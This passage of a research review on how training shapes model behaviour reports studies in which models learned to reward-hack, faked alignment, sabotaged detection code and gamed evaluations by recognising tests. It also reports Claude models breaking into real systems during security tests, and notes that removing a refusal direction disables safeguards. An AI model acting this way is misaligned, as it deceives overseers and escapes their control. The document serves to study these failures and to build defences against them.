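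Researchers began with a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat and trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where those tricks worked. As the model learned to exploit the rewards, its misalignment scores rose on all of their evaluations at about the same time, although nothing in the training rewarded misalignment as such. The model reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

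Standard safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in many agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the safety training had fixed the problem.

The most informative result came when MacDiarmid and colleagues changed a few words to tell the model during training that exploiting the rewards was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model exploited them just as often, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the insecure code for a security class, the same actions affected the model's wider conduct differently when the context made them innocent. Learning to cheat was therefore enough to cause broad misalignment in the original runs, but only when the model had no permission to cheat.

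The experiment does not show how often this would happen unaided, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where they would work. OpenAI's results were also milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. Even so, the toxic persona feature was more active in it.

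The evidence partly supports both views. Reinforcement learning gave the model a habit of cheating that it hardly had after pretraining, which supports the view that later phases create dispositions. But the cheating also spread to sabotage, and this spread depended on a sentence of context. That is hard to explain unless the model had already learned which kinds of conduct go together. Pretraining is the obvious source of that association, because human writing is full of characters who cheat, lie and harm others.

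Nobody has directly tested whether fine-tuning only selects a character from the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of well-behaved AIs to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, but the pretraining data still contained many villains. Their filtered data would not settle the question either, because the filter targeted text about AI and evil machines and left human villains in place. A better test would be to pretrain one model on text with few malicious characters of any kind and another on ordinary text, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If the first model became as malicious as the second, it would be hard to argue that fine-tuning had only selected an existing character.

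### Root-cause investigations at laboratories

AI companies now face the same question about models that have caused real incidents. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work with more immediate uses in safety, including forensic investigation of unwanted behaviour and research to anticipate how training will affect alignment. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a poorer record of why they acted. According to Lindsey, an investigation often depends on what the model was representing internally when it acted, or on which features of the situation influenced it.

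Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

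Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents it discusses to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It describes these problems in the finished models but does not identify the training phase that produced them. Identifying it would require comparing checkpoints from before and after each phase, and preferably repeating part of the training with different data.

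Outsiders can compare the effects of training stages only if a developer publishes the whole training process. Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, does so for its Olmo models, and in September 2026 it described how researchers at Goodfire had used these materials. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, had improved Olmo's general abilities. It had also made the model more willing to answer dangerous requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions.

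Goodfire traced part of this change to individual training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then tested targeted changes to the data to try to reduce the harm while keeping the other improvements. They also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond, a change that people would be unlikely to think to test for.

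The comparison started from a checkpoint that could already write the dangerous answers, so it can explain why preference training made them more common but not where the ability came from. Tracing the ability's origin would require repeating the analysis on the much larger pretraining dataset.

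## Forecasting capabilities and behaviour during training

Goodfire's researchers worked out what preference training had done to Olmo after that training was over. A developer would rather know early enough to stop the run or change the data. Early warning might be possible because components often form before the ability they support shows up in tests, but Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for it is retrospective. Researchers let the run finish, find a signal in the completed mechanism, and go back through the saved checkpoints to show that the signal changed first. The progress measures for grokking work this way, as does detection with the local learning coefficient, which has matched known transitions after the event but has not yet predicted one.

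### The trouble with hindsight

A training run has thousands of measurable quantities, and many of them change shortly before any given event. Suppose a capability appears at step 10,000 and a researcher looks through 200 signals, each with a 5 per cent chance of jumping in the preceding 1,000 steps for an unrelated reason. About ten will look like warnings. The researcher can also choose the threshold and the definition of the event after seeing the results. If every run in the study gained the capability, the researcher cannot estimate the signal's false alarm rate in runs that never gain it.

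A prospective test removes these choices by fixing the signal, the threshold and the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. In many studies, researchers instead fit a rule to some finished runs and check it on held-out runs. This does test the rule, but it is a weaker test because the researchers may have known roughly how the held-out runs ended when they decided what to study.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a promising signal that is not yet a forecast. A measure of an image network's internal activity separated altered training runs from a healthy one about eight epochs before the network's clustering accuracy did. According to the paper, the thresholds were chosen after the fact and each condition had only one random seed. The signal also didn't show whether a run would improve or get worse, since in one case the early separation preceded an improvement.

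Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted sudden changes in 75 fine-tuning runs of three image classifiers with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The underlying measure was:

separability = between-class scatter / (between-class scatter + within-class scatter)

The measure of class separation approaches 1 when the network's representations of different classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. A transition was any change of more than 5 per cent of the starting value between two measurements. Runs with more transitions tended to end with lower accuracy, but deeper networks had both more transitions and lower accuracy. The table gives the correlations with final accuracy.

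| Test | Transition count | Number of layers | Transition count, controlling for architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.84 | −0.93 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | −0.45 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted pictures) | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

None of the values in the last column is statistically significant. A looser control, which treats depth as a single number, left a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100. Jithendrakumar calculated even this correlation across finished runs, without holding out any outcomes. The count also covers the whole run, so it is complete only once the final accuracy is available.

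### Which passages a model will memorise

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a trial run using less compute could show which passages a large model would memorise. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly. They predicted that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise whatever the trial model memorised.

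Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorised, and recall is the share of its memorised passages that were predicted. Recall matters more here because a miss means the developer trains an expensive model that leaks memorised text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial model.

| Trial model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.956 | 0.197 |
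| 410 million, fully trained | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4 billion, fully trained | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9 billion, fully trained | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion, 16% of the way through training | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12 billion, 58% of the way through | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12 billion, 86% of the way through | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the large model memorised 1,000 passages, the 1.4-billion-parameter model would fail to predict 446 of them. Biderman and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on small models or early checkpoints to show that a passage will not be memorised, unless the trial uses a sizeable part of the full training budget. When the trial budget was about 10 per cent of the full budget or more, the smallest model that could use the whole trial budget gave the best forecasts. They suggest putting sensitive passages early in the trial run, so that it covers them.

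The large model already existed, so this was not strictly a forecast. But hindsight is unlikely to have biased the result in the rule's favour, because the rule had no adjustable parameters to tune to the answer and the result was mostly negative.

### Emergence laws

For capabilities, a small model's failure is even less informative, because every model below a certain level may score at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information out of such models. They fine-tuned each one on the task itself, which made the ability appear at an earlier point in pretraining, and more fine-tuning data made it appear earlier still. For a given amount of data they modelled accuracy as:

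accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the emergence point, the loss below which accuracy starts to rise. They then fitted a curve for how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

This is the emergence law. Setting D to the small number of examples in the prompt gives E, the predicted point at which a model can do the task from a prompt alone.

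Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point. They also left out later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could predict emergence. It succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed at the task on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 3.9 times less on school mathematics, 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions.

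The researchers fitted the law without the larger models' scores, so in that sense the scores were held out. But they chose four tasks on which they knew the ability would emerge, and compared several forms of the law on those same tasks. The figure for mathematics is also based on the earliest success, although a later attempt with more data narrowly failed.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast whose answer was not already known. They predicted that the ability to solve APPS, a hard programming test that all the Llama 2 models failed, would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because checking it would take a larger model trained on the same data. The method also does not reveal the mechanism, so they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability that is already there.

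### When reward hacking will take over

Reward hacking has attracted the most practical forecasts. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of failures in reinforcement learning from human feedback that separates reward hacking from collapse, in which the learned reward and outside measures of quality both fall. Barez and colleagues report that a model fitted to diagnostics such as the reward model's uncertainty, the policy's drift and the diversity of outputs predicts future reward hacking with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.82. This means that, given one case that led to hacking and one that did not, the model gives the first a higher risk score 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

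An AUC of 0.82 is less useful when hacking is rare. A predictor with that AUC might catch 70 per cent of real cases and raise false alarms in 20 per cent of the others. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints precede hacking, it would raise 7 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Barez and colleagues do not report whether the runs used to calculate the AUC were separate from those used to fit the model, so it cannot count as a prospective result.

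Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, came closer to a forecast. They trained small language models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole, such as a test function that the model could define for itself, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, so the starting rate was not enough to forecast it.

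Their simulator ignores the network's parameters. For each problem it keeps the probabilities, S, that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated attempts, B, and updates the probabilities:

S(t+1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B)

The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the β term adds new ones, including hacks that spread from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues fitted both terms to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted onset for a four-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes not used to fit the simulator. The predicted median onset was typically off by 11.3 per cent, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true order. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other runs was less accurate (23.5 per cent and 0.67), because onset varies so much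 by chance.

The fit did not use these outcomes. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Deng and colleagues used the simulator alone to choose four orderings of the training problems, and only then trained models on them. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and accuracy without hacking was slightly higher. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start early.

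The simulator needs earlier runs in which the same kind of hack occurred, a detector that recognises it, and the same pool of problems, so it could not predict hacks that exploit a loophole nobody has found.

### Persona features as a warning

Internal signals might help detect failures that no behavioural detector catches. Wang and colleagues could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones by the activity of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, sometimes on a single prompt. However, they had used some of the same misaligned models to choose the feature, so this was not a held-out test.

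With 5 per cent bad training data, the feature's activity rose while the misalignment score was still zero, which is closer to an early warning. But those models never became measurably misaligned, so the signal would be a false alarm unless the developer went on to add more bad data.

Wang and colleagues also ranked features by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without any test for misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone who didn't know what had gone wrong could therefore have found them, but would have had to recognise which of the hundred mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy, since the misbehaviour was already known and simple to detect.

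*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona direction before any misaligned model exists. This rules out one form of hindsight, choosing the direction to fit the outcome. It supports the claim that the structure exists before the misalignment, but an early-warning test would also have to predict which future fine-tuning runs will produce misaligned models.

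### A blind test on induction heads

The most careful prospective test so far concerns the induction circuit. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. To forecast it, Howe set an alarm to go off when a previous-token head, the earlier half of the circuit, passed a fixed strength. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying, and the order of the alarms across networks was almost the same as the order in which copying emerged (rank correlation 0.977).

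The training loss gave an equally accurate order, but with a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it detected the change as it happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't show early warning unless the lead time is also reported.

Howe then published the frozen rule, including a 300-step window for each forecast, and trained new networks. The window contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised no alarms for these networks.

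Howe next tried to break the rule with a language in which information about the previous token is useful for its own sake. The alarm now went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the previous-token head removed these false alarms. The 975-step gap also turned out to depend on the settings, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs the alarm came at about 84 per cent of the time to emergence, which led to a proportional rule:

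1.11 × alarm time ≤ emergence time ≤ 1.36 × alarm time

This held in all five new runs at an untried learning rate. The forecast is loose, however, because an alarm at step 5,500 gives a window from about step 6,100 to 7,500, which is not much narrower than the whole range across the original 30 seeds.

The result is a small exception to the general conclusion of Barez and colleagues. It covers one capability in tiny networks, and researchers had known that capability's precursor since 2022. Public checkpoints from three families of larger models show the same order of events, but there is usually only one run per configuration, so researchers cannot use them to test the timing of individual runs.

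Howe's experiments on grokking show that less specific signals can be unreliable. One measure based on the spectrum of a network's activity appeared to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it failed on new runs because it had mostly detected the experimenter's intervention. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and images in either direction. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes to forecast grokking from a threshold set in a short pilot run. That threshold was stable across seeds, but given Howe's results, each new task would need its own blind test.

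### What a convincing test would require

A convincing test of whether an internal signal can forecast a large language model's behaviour would begin with a forecast registered with an outside party before the training run. The forecast would specify the behaviour, the score at which it counts as present, the internal signal, the alarm threshold and a time window. The test would then compare this forecast with simpler ones based on the loss curve, smaller models or the training settings alone, since the internal signal adds something only if it predicts better than they do.

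The test would also need many runs in which the behaviour cannot develop, including some where the precursor is useful for another reason. Howe had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs with the right version of the alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a false alarm.

No laboratory will train a frontier model 300 times, but a laboratory could run the blocked comparisons at small scale and forecast several hundred separate skills in its one large run. These should include some skills that the developers expect never to appear. The forecasts would not be independent, but the test would at least show how often the method is wrong at frontier scale.

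### From a forecast to an intervention

Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could act on such a signal during training:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, such as a test score or an internal measure.
2. Set the acceptable range in advance, along with the response if the quantity leaves it.
3. Intervene when that happens, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
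4. Re-evaluate the model, and keep checking that the behaviour does not return.

They find that no published system runs this whole loop at scale. The persona-vector experiments cover its steps for fine-tuning, but only in fairly small models.

Setting the acceptable range in advance stops a developer under pressure from excusing a bad reading, but it does not help if training corrupts the reading. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, describes a diagnostic for reward hacking that shared features with the reward. Before training, its values ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, almost every answer scored near 0.99, although almost all of them were wrong. The final check therefore needs a measure that neither the reward nor the intervention has acted on.

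If a developer changes the training data after an alarm and no reward hacking follows, the change may have worked, or there may have been nothing to prevent. The developer could distinguish these cases by forking the run at the alarm and letting one copy continue unchanged, in isolation. This doubles the compute needed for the remaining training, but a developer could do it for a random sample of alarms.

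## Using developmental evidence in safety and dependability arguments

A developer who monitors a training run and sees no alarms may want to cite this as a reason to release the model. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. Writing such a case requires the developer to state every premise, including those that developmental evidence cannot support.

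### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence consists of test results, measurements and other facts that people can trust. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. A model's failure in 50 test attacks supports the claim only if the tests resemble real attacks and the testers got the best performance they could out of the model.

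A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. It can contradict the claim, cast doubt on the evidence or show that the claim does not follow from the evidence. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Its behaviour in the tests was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

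Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's internal activity a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. A possible defeater for this result is that the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of exposing it. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened, but they say anyone using the method has to check for it.

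### From fault to error to failure

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. In a 2004 paper that became a standard reference, Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues described how a service breaks down:

fault → error → failure

A fault is the underlying cause, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that arises when something activates the fault. A failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. A fault can stay dormant for years if no input activates it.

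The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained to find cheese illustrates the chain. In the second stage of training, the network's parameters encode a rule for reaching the top-left corner. This rule is the fault, but it does no harm while the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network computes the wrong direction (the error) and the mouse walks away from the cheese (the failure).

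The chain can also continue from one system to another. A loophole in a reward is a fault in the training set-up. Training on that reward may give the model a habit of cheating, which is a fault in the model. If a hospital uses the model in its scheduling software, the model's failures become faults in that software.

Behavioural tests detect failures, and a monitor on the model's internal activity may detect errors before they affect the output. Developmental evidence could in principle reveal the underlying fault while it is still dormant. Recognising the fault is difficult because engineers have no specification for a learned component such as an attention head, as they can have for ordinary code.

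### What existing methods require of training

Safety engineers were working on this problem long before large language models existed. In the early 2000s, industry mostly limited neural networks in safety-critical work to giving advice, because no one had produced a convincing argument for trusting them further. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, divided the claim that a network is acceptably safe into four goals:

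- The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Repeatable behaviour is the requirement closest to developmental interpretability. It requires that learning not cause the network to give a wrong answer where it previously gave a right one. Ungrokking, in which a network loses a general ability through further training on part of its old data, would violate this requirement. Kurd and Kelly mention the simple precaution of letting the network learn during development but not after deployment. The safety argument then stays valid, but the network cannot adapt.

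They thought that studying inputs and outputs alone was not enough to meet the requirement that the network compute the intended function. They wanted engineers to analyse the weights, but acknowledged that ordinary networks spread their functions across the weights in ways people cannot understand. They saw modular networks as one possible remedy, and also proposed a safety lifecycle for networks that represent their knowledge in symbolic form. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, a more recent paper by Lee and colleagues, supports the idea that modularity helps. It reports that when a classifier does divide into smaller networks, checking the parts is more efficient than checking the whole.

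Kurd and Kelly also distinguish arguments about a product from arguments about the process that made it, and prefer arguments about the product. A record that developers filtered the training data is evidence about the process, while a measurement showing that a circuit is absent from a checkpoint is evidence about the product, at least at that checkpoint. Developmental evidence can link the two by showing whether a step in the process had its intended effect on the network.

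AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. It covers the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers have to justify why their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They also log their training choices, such as the type of model, and the reasons for them. They then verify the model on data that the training team has not seen.

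Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but no one can do this for a single weight in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for evidence about the data and the learning process, an approach it calls learning assurance. Under its guidance, which reached its second issue in 2024, developers also have to show that the model generalises to new data, tolerates small disturbances and still works after they convert it to the form that runs on the aircraft.

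A developer can largely follow either method without knowing which mechanisms formed inside the network, or when. Both methods also work best for a narrow function, such as recognising a runway, where engineers can specify the correct output and the conditions the data should cover, which no one can do for a general-purpose chatbot.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on assurance, are more doubtful about trusting the network at all. They consider an assurance case finished when its writers have searched hard for defeaters and believe that no realistic new information would change the decision. In 2024 they argued that classical assurance depends on thoroughly understanding critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Their dependability approach is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some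 of them conventional programs. They accept that some guards will need machine learning, because a guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles. They recommend diversity for guards of this kind.

Developmental evidence could help test whether guards are diverse. If two guards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases independently, 1 per cent of dangerous cases get past both. If the other guard also misses half of the cases that one misses, the figure rises to 5 per cent. Michaelov and colleagues found that even networks with different architectures made very similar predictions when trained on the same data. The study compared word probabilities, not mistakes about danger, but it suggests that changing the architecture alone may add little diversity.

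### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers have recently begun to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These cases often use an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot cause unacceptable harm. Lee, Zhu and colleagues cite a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues that applies this argument to cyberattacks, using tests of what the model can do.

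Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain why the older approach transfers poorly. A safety case for an aircraft starts from a precise specification, known hazards and components that engineers understand, while developers discover many of a frontier model's capabilities only after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument is often comparative, for example that the system is no worse than the one it replaces. If a company builds on another firm's model, updates it does not control may also invalidate its safety case.

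The paper's template sorts evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. These may overlap. An ablation, for example, is an experiment that also provides information about a mechanism. Including mechanistic evidence gives developmental findings a recognised place in a safety case, but doesn't make them any stronger. The paper also says that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms, and that arguments based on understanding components therefore cannot fully apply.

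### An argument from a mechanism that never formed

To argue that a model lacks a hazardous capability because the mechanism for it never formed, a developer needs to support four premises. The table lists evidence that could support each premise, and weaker evidence that is easy to mistake for it.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessity:** the capability cannot develop without the mechanism. | Training runs in which researchers block the mechanism and confirm that its function is gone | Ablations of a finished network; checkpoints in which the mechanism and the capability appear together |
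| **Detection:** a detector would have found the mechanism if it had formed. | Blind tests on runs where it forms and runs where it cannot | A match with transitions that researchers already knew about |
| **No substitute:** no other mechanism in this model provides the capability. | Searches for substitutes in blocked runs; strong behavioural tests of this model | Failure to find a second mechanism in one network |
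| **Durability:** later training cannot cheaply create the capability. | Attempts to teach it to the model within a stated budget | A low test score before any further training |

The premise about substitutes follows from the necessity premise, because a mechanism is necessary only if nothing else can do its job. It is still useful to separate the two because they need different evidence. Blocked runs can show that a mechanism is necessary in small models with particular training data. The developer needs a further reason to believe that the large model, with different data and more capacity, has not developed a substitute.

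Experiments so far are discouraging for claims that an ability requires a particular mechanism. BERT learned much of its grammar with syntactic attention suppressed, and the HAPAX models learned to answer from examples with very little copying. A rare technical skill might depend more heavily on one mechanism than these ordinary language abilities do, but developers would need positive evidence of this. O'Brien and colleagues prevented biological knowledge from developing, but they did so by removing the relevant data rather than blocking a known mechanism.

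The detection premise depends on the detector's miss rate, which is how often it fails to flag the mechanism when the mechanism is present. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind. He is optimistic that the field can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Nanda is discussing misalignment in general, where researchers may not know what they are looking for. A negative result from a detector for one specified mechanism could tell us more, provided that somebody has measured the detector's miss rate.

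That measurement has to use realistic cases. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail to detect real strategic deception. Similarly, a detector that reliably finds a mechanism that researchers have planted in one attention head might miss a version spread over many heads.

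False alarms need a separate check. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Regions of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

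A detector that often reports structure in random networks may be responding to something other than the mechanism, in which case a negative result is also weak evidence that the mechanism is absent. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. They also raise the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available observations can single out one explanation. If two mechanisms would produce the same measurements, researchers cannot tell which one the network has by collecting more data of the same kind.

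Durability has the best experimental support, at least for knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long fine-tuning on the missing subject. Those models could still use facts supplied in the prompt, so a developer would also have to specify in the safety case whether users can give the model documents or a search tool. Missing skills may be easier to restore than missing facts. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring out an ability well before prompting alone does. A developer therefore has to test durability by training the model on the hazardous task in secure conditions, as well as by prompting it.

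### Working through the numbers

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the mechanism formed. The detector misses the mechanism in 20 per cent of the runs where it forms, and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. If the detector stays silent, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that the mechanism formed:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

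In 1,000 such runs, the mechanism would form in 100, and the detector would miss it in 20 of those. The detector would also be silent in 855 of the other 900 runs, so the mechanism would be present in 20 of the 875 silent runs.

Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that another mechanism provides the capability, and that this is independent both of whether the main mechanism formed and of what the detector did. The chance that the model has at least one of the two mechanisms is:

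1 − (1 − 0.023) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 12%

This calculation cautiously treats either mechanism as enough for the capability. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Main mechanism formed | At least one mechanism formed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 12.1% |
| No detector | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Miss rate of 50% | 5.5% | 15.0% |
| Miss rate of zero | 0% | 10.0% |
| 5% chance of an alternative | 2.3% | 7.2% |
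| 30% chance of an alternative | 2.3% | 31.6% |

The detector is useful because the total risk would be 19 per cent without it. But making it perfect would remove only about two more percentage points, while halving the chance of an alternative mechanism would remove five. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the mechanism was not necessary. Language models have often developed substitutes in blocking experiments, so the 10 per cent estimate for an alternative may be too low.

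The assumption of independence can fail in either direction, depending on why the mechanism is absent. If researchers penalised the mechanism while the training data still rewarded the capability, training continued to favour a substitute, as it did when Şahin and colleagues penalised induction heads. If the mechanism is absent because almost nothing in the data required it, a substitute is less likely too. A developer who knows the training history can tell these cases apart, but someone who sees only the finished network may not be able to.

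Showing by experiment that a capability is unlikely to develop through an alternative mechanism takes many runs, as ruling out false alarms does. If researchers block the known mechanism in ten runs and the capability never appears, the true rate at which it develops another way could still be as high as 26 per cent. Getting this limit below 10 per cent would take 29 runs in which the capability never appears. In practice these runs would use small models, so the developer would also need an argument that larger models do not develop more alternative mechanisms.

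A behavioural test of the actual model helps more directly, because it can reveal the capability whichever mechanism provides it. Suppose the test fails to show the capability in 30 per cent of models that have it, never passes a model that lacks it, and makes its mistakes independently of the detector. If the model fails the test, the 12.1 per cent falls to:

(0.121 × 0.30) / (0.121 × 0.30 + 0.879) ≈ 4.0%

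In this example the test reduces the total more than a perfect detector would. The detector still reduces it, and gives some protection if the model recognises the test and hides what it can do, as long as the same problem does not affect both the test and the detector. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that someone could create the capability with a little further training, the total rises again to about 9 per cent.

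### An argument from a component that is present

A developer may also want to argue that a safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, will persist because the model contains a component sufficient to produce it. This argument holds only if the component exists in the deployed model and produces the behaviour across the conditions of use, nothing else in the model overrides it, and later training does not remove it.

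It is hard to show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour, because an experiment covers only the inputs that the researchers tried. Suppose a component adds 4 to the log-odds that a model refuses. On plain requests, the rest of the network subtracts 1, leaving 3, so the model refuses 95 per cent of the time. On requests framed as fiction, the rest subtracts 6, leaving −2, so the model refuses only 12 per cent of the time. The component adds the same amount in both cases, but an experiment on plain requests alone would have found it sufficient for refusal.

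The argument from absence doesn't have this weakness. If a mechanism is both necessary for a capability and missing from the network, no prompt will produce that capability unless the prompt itself supplies what is missing. The argument from presence, however, requires the component to succeed every time, including against people who are searching for an exception.

Redundancy also weakens a claim that a capability is absent, because a second mechanism may provide it, but strengthens a claim that a safe behaviour will persist, because the behaviour can survive the loss of one component. A safeguard is weaker if it depends on a single component. Google DeepMind cites earlier work showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, so removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can use that result to disable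 the safeguard.

Developmental evidence could help most with the premise about later training. A developer could measure the component at every checkpoint during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and ablate it at some of them to confirm that the behaviour still depends on it. If the component weakened while the refusal rate stayed the same, the developer would have reason to investigate before users found an exception. The behaviour might have moved to another component, as the bracket-matching function did in Pythia-1B, in which case evidence about the old component would no longer support the argument.

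Supplying a component during training so that the behaviour develops earlier would show that the component is sufficient for development. That would not be enough for a dependability argument either, because the finished model might still lose or override the behaviour. The persona-vector experiments suggest a more modest use of developmental evidence. Developers can use these methods to check whether fine-tuning has moved a model towards a known bad trait, which could support a claim that this particular trait has not grown.

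### Confidence from theory

Both arguments involve claims about untested cases, such as unknown substitutes and unfamiliar prompts. Researchers disagree about what should justify confidence in them.

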